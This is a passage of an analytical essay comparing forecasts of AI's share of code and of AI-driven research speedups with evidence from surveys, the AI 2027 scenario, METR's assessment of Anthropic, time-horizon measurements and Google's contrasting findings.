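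| Scott: 95% of code | 2030 | Not yet due | Microsoft: 20% to 30% in some projects in April 2025 | 65% expected for 2027 |

When Amodei's first deadline passed, AI's share of code across the industry was less than half of what he had predicted, and Sonar's survey figure is probably too high. Sonar used a looser category than Google's and, according to EconoTimes, surveyed only people who had used AI at work in the preceding year. Managers give higher estimates. In a survey for the software company New Relic, published in June 2026, 67% of 200 technology decision-makers put AI's share of their organisation's weekly code between 51% and 75%. They worked at larger companies that already used AI for software engineering, but most of their answers were still below 90%.

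Amodei defended the forecast in an October 2025 conversation with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff. He said the 90% figure was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. This claim is narrower than the original and may not hold even for Anthropic, since a spokesperson told Fortune three months later that the company-wide share was between 70% and 90%. The forecast was still much closer for Anthropic than for anyone else with a published figure.

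By February 2026, Amodei was calling the share of lines AI writes a very weak criterion. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that writing lines of code is a long way from doing 90% of software tasks from start to finish, and further still from companies needing 90% fewer engineers. Pichai had drawn a similar distinction eight months earlier. Amodei also estimated in the interview that coding models were giving a total speedup of perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months before. His estimate for roughly the time when Pichai reported a 10% gain, with AI supplying 30% of Google's code, was therefore no higher than Pichai's, even though AI wrote a far larger share of the code at Amodei's company.

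Zuckerberg's forecast is harder to judge because "development" could mean writing code or all of an engineer's work. AI was generating more than half of Google's new code well before April 2026, and Meta may have passed that mark too. The claim that AI would do half of all engineering work is much stronger, and AI's share of new code can't confirm it.

Respondents to Sonar's survey expected AI's share of their code to rise to 55% in 2026 and 65% in 2027. If it kept rising by ten percentage points a year, it would reach 95% in 2030, matching Scott's forecast. But people's guesses about their own future work are weak evidence, and the last few points may be the hardest to gain.

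### Pichai's expectations in June 2025

Pichai estimated that engineering velocity had increased by 10% as of June 2025. A small gain by then doesn't refute a forecast of large gains in 2026 or 2027. He expected the number to rise once agents became more robust, but he did not say how far or by when.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Pichai also predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, would arrive slightly after 2030. He thought the definition mattered less than the dramatic progress he expected by then. He described AI as capable of recursively improving itself and said it would "dramatically accelerate creation itself". He evidently saw no conflict between a 10% gain in 2025 and enormous effects within a few years.

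There are two possible explanations for why AI writes a high share of the code but raises velocity only slightly. Bottlenecks in design, review and organisation may hold the gain down, in which case velocity will lag however much code AI writes. Or the 10% may be an early figure in a steep rise, from a time when AI mostly completed lines, and agents would soon take over the slower parts of the job as well. Both explanations could apply, to different work or at different times. Forecasts of very fast progress depend on the steep rise continuing.

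### How *AI 2027* measures research speed

Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* on April 3, 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors. *AI 2027* tracks this with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much research progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it.

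In the scenario, the multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to about 2 by the end of that year and 3 in January 2027. By September 2027 it is 50, so a year's worth of ordinary progress takes about a week.

The multiplier covers only better algorithms, meaning better ways of designing and training models. The scenario attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and the other half to companies using more computing power, which AI researchers don't directly speed up. If *m* is the multiplier, then

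overall speed of progress = (*m* + 1) / 2.

A multiplier of 1.5 therefore makes overall progress only 25% faster, and a multiplier of 3 doubles its speed. A 10% gain in engineering velocity affects how fast models improve only indirectly, through several intermediate steps.

In December 2025, the authors released a new forecasting model that put the full automation of coding roughly three years later than their earlier model had, largely because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Events in 2026 then led many forecasters to expect full automation sooner.

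### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct test so far of the scenario's multipliers took place at Anthropic. METR, the nonprofit whose trial found that AI slowed developers down in early 2025, sent staff there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

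The published part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the capability score that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. METR estimated that Anthropic's score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025.

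The baseline starts in March 2024, before the switch to reasoning models, which by Epoch's figures have improved more than twice as fast as other models. Some of the apparent acceleration since October 2025 could therefore be due to that earlier switch.

METR had more evidence than this, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is a plausible reason, and METR was free to state its main conclusions, but outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on how much of the acceleration came from AI, which is the most important question.

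That trust has some basis. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, and its conclusion went against what its staff had expected, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's numbers were also close to METR's. In August the company said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR used figures from the private version of that document to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

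The wording mattered because a doubling is a formal threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed low catastrophic risks, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What a doubling would mean for *AI 2027* and for the 10%

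Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, puts METR's finding several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. By the formula above, the multiplier is 3 if overall progress has doubled and better algorithms account for all of the increase. The scenario reaches that multiplier in January 2027, whereas METR's assessment ended in October 2026.

METR's central estimate supports the scenario, but its range is wide enough that the scenario could already be too fast. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the multiplier is about 1.5. The scenario reached that multiplier in early 2026, so Anthropic would be more than half a year behind it.

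The scenario's most dramatic predictions are also still ahead. The multiplier can go from 3 to 50 in eight months only if each improvement in AI speeds up the next one, and a year of faster progress doesn't show that this will happen. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup of the researchers themselves. The reasoning in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, runs as follows:

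1. Computing power contributes part of the progress, so for the whole to double, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast.
2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays fixed, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour.
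3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required speedup keeps growing. Cotra's rough guess for late 2026 is a factor of ten.

Under the same model, if AI had made researchers 10% more productive, a gain like Google's, algorithms would have improved about 5% faster (the square root of 1.1 is about 1.05). Overall progress would have been only 2% or 3% faster, too small a difference for any benchmark to detect. So if Anthropic's researchers are working as if they had ten times the labour, that is a very large change from anything like Pichai's 10%, and it happened in under a year and a half.

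That would strongly support the steep curve, but the tenfold figure comes from adding assumptions to an uncertain estimate. Cotra notes that it is close to the twelvefold uplift Anthropic employees have informally reported. In METR's 2025 trial, though, developers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, so the agreement is weak evidence.

### Longer tasks, but mostly ones with clear answers

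METR's other November result measures the models directly. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year.

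The growth rate is more reliable than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour figure could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62.

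This supports the idea that Pichai's 10% was an early point, since the tools behind it date from when models could reliably do only much shorter tasks. But METR's long tasks have answers that a computer can check, unlike much of an engineer's work. METR also tested judgement by asking models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic similarly says that, in its own work, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but remains much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue.

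Real work inside AI companies also looks harder than the tests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That suggests a horizon of a few hours at OpenAI, several times shorter than the 27 hours on METR's tasks. Results varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

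*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) emphasizes this gap the most. It compares estimates of the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. Extrapolating from METR's tests and capability scores gives almost 27 hours for the best models in September 2026. Naam's estimates from internal company data are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

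A gap of more than a hundredfold is probably too large to take literally. Some requests inside a company may be impossible for anyone, as Naam's critics pointed out, and others depend on context that nobody wrote down. But an agent that fails one in five short tasks needs a person to check nearly everything it does, so AI can write most of a company's code while its engineers stay busy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reaches a similar view of OpenAI's own work. Its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, and many felt that agents were speeding up research, but the company expected overall progress to lag behind those measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

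On this evidence, the steep curve better describes what the models can do, and bottlenecks better explain why companies get less out of them than the tests suggest. The 10% gain was an early figure, but that alone doesn't mean velocity at Google has since risen as steeply as time horizons have.

### Why Google and METR reached different findings

In the same month that METR finished its work at Anthropic, Google reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic differs from Google, perhaps because it has better coding agents or its researchers hand more of their work to them. METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers' models, as one would expect if Anthropic had sped up more than its competitors. METR said the drop could also mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are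 less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

METR and Google also measured different things. METR's published estimate compares how fast test scores rose before and after October 2025 on tasks with clear answers, while Google assessed the whole process of developing a model. If AI mainly helps a company improve its models on well-specified tasks, scores on those tasks could rise twice as fast while the whole process sped up much less. Google's finding is also compatible with a modest acceleration, whereas METR published a central estimate with a wide range around it.

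The comparison also depends on the period and on which models are counted. METR's data ran up to October 2026 and included models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that if only public models are counted, one could argue that Anthropic's rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump when its Mythos model appeared. Google's finding mostly reflects work done with older agents, so a similar speedup at Google might not have shown up yet.
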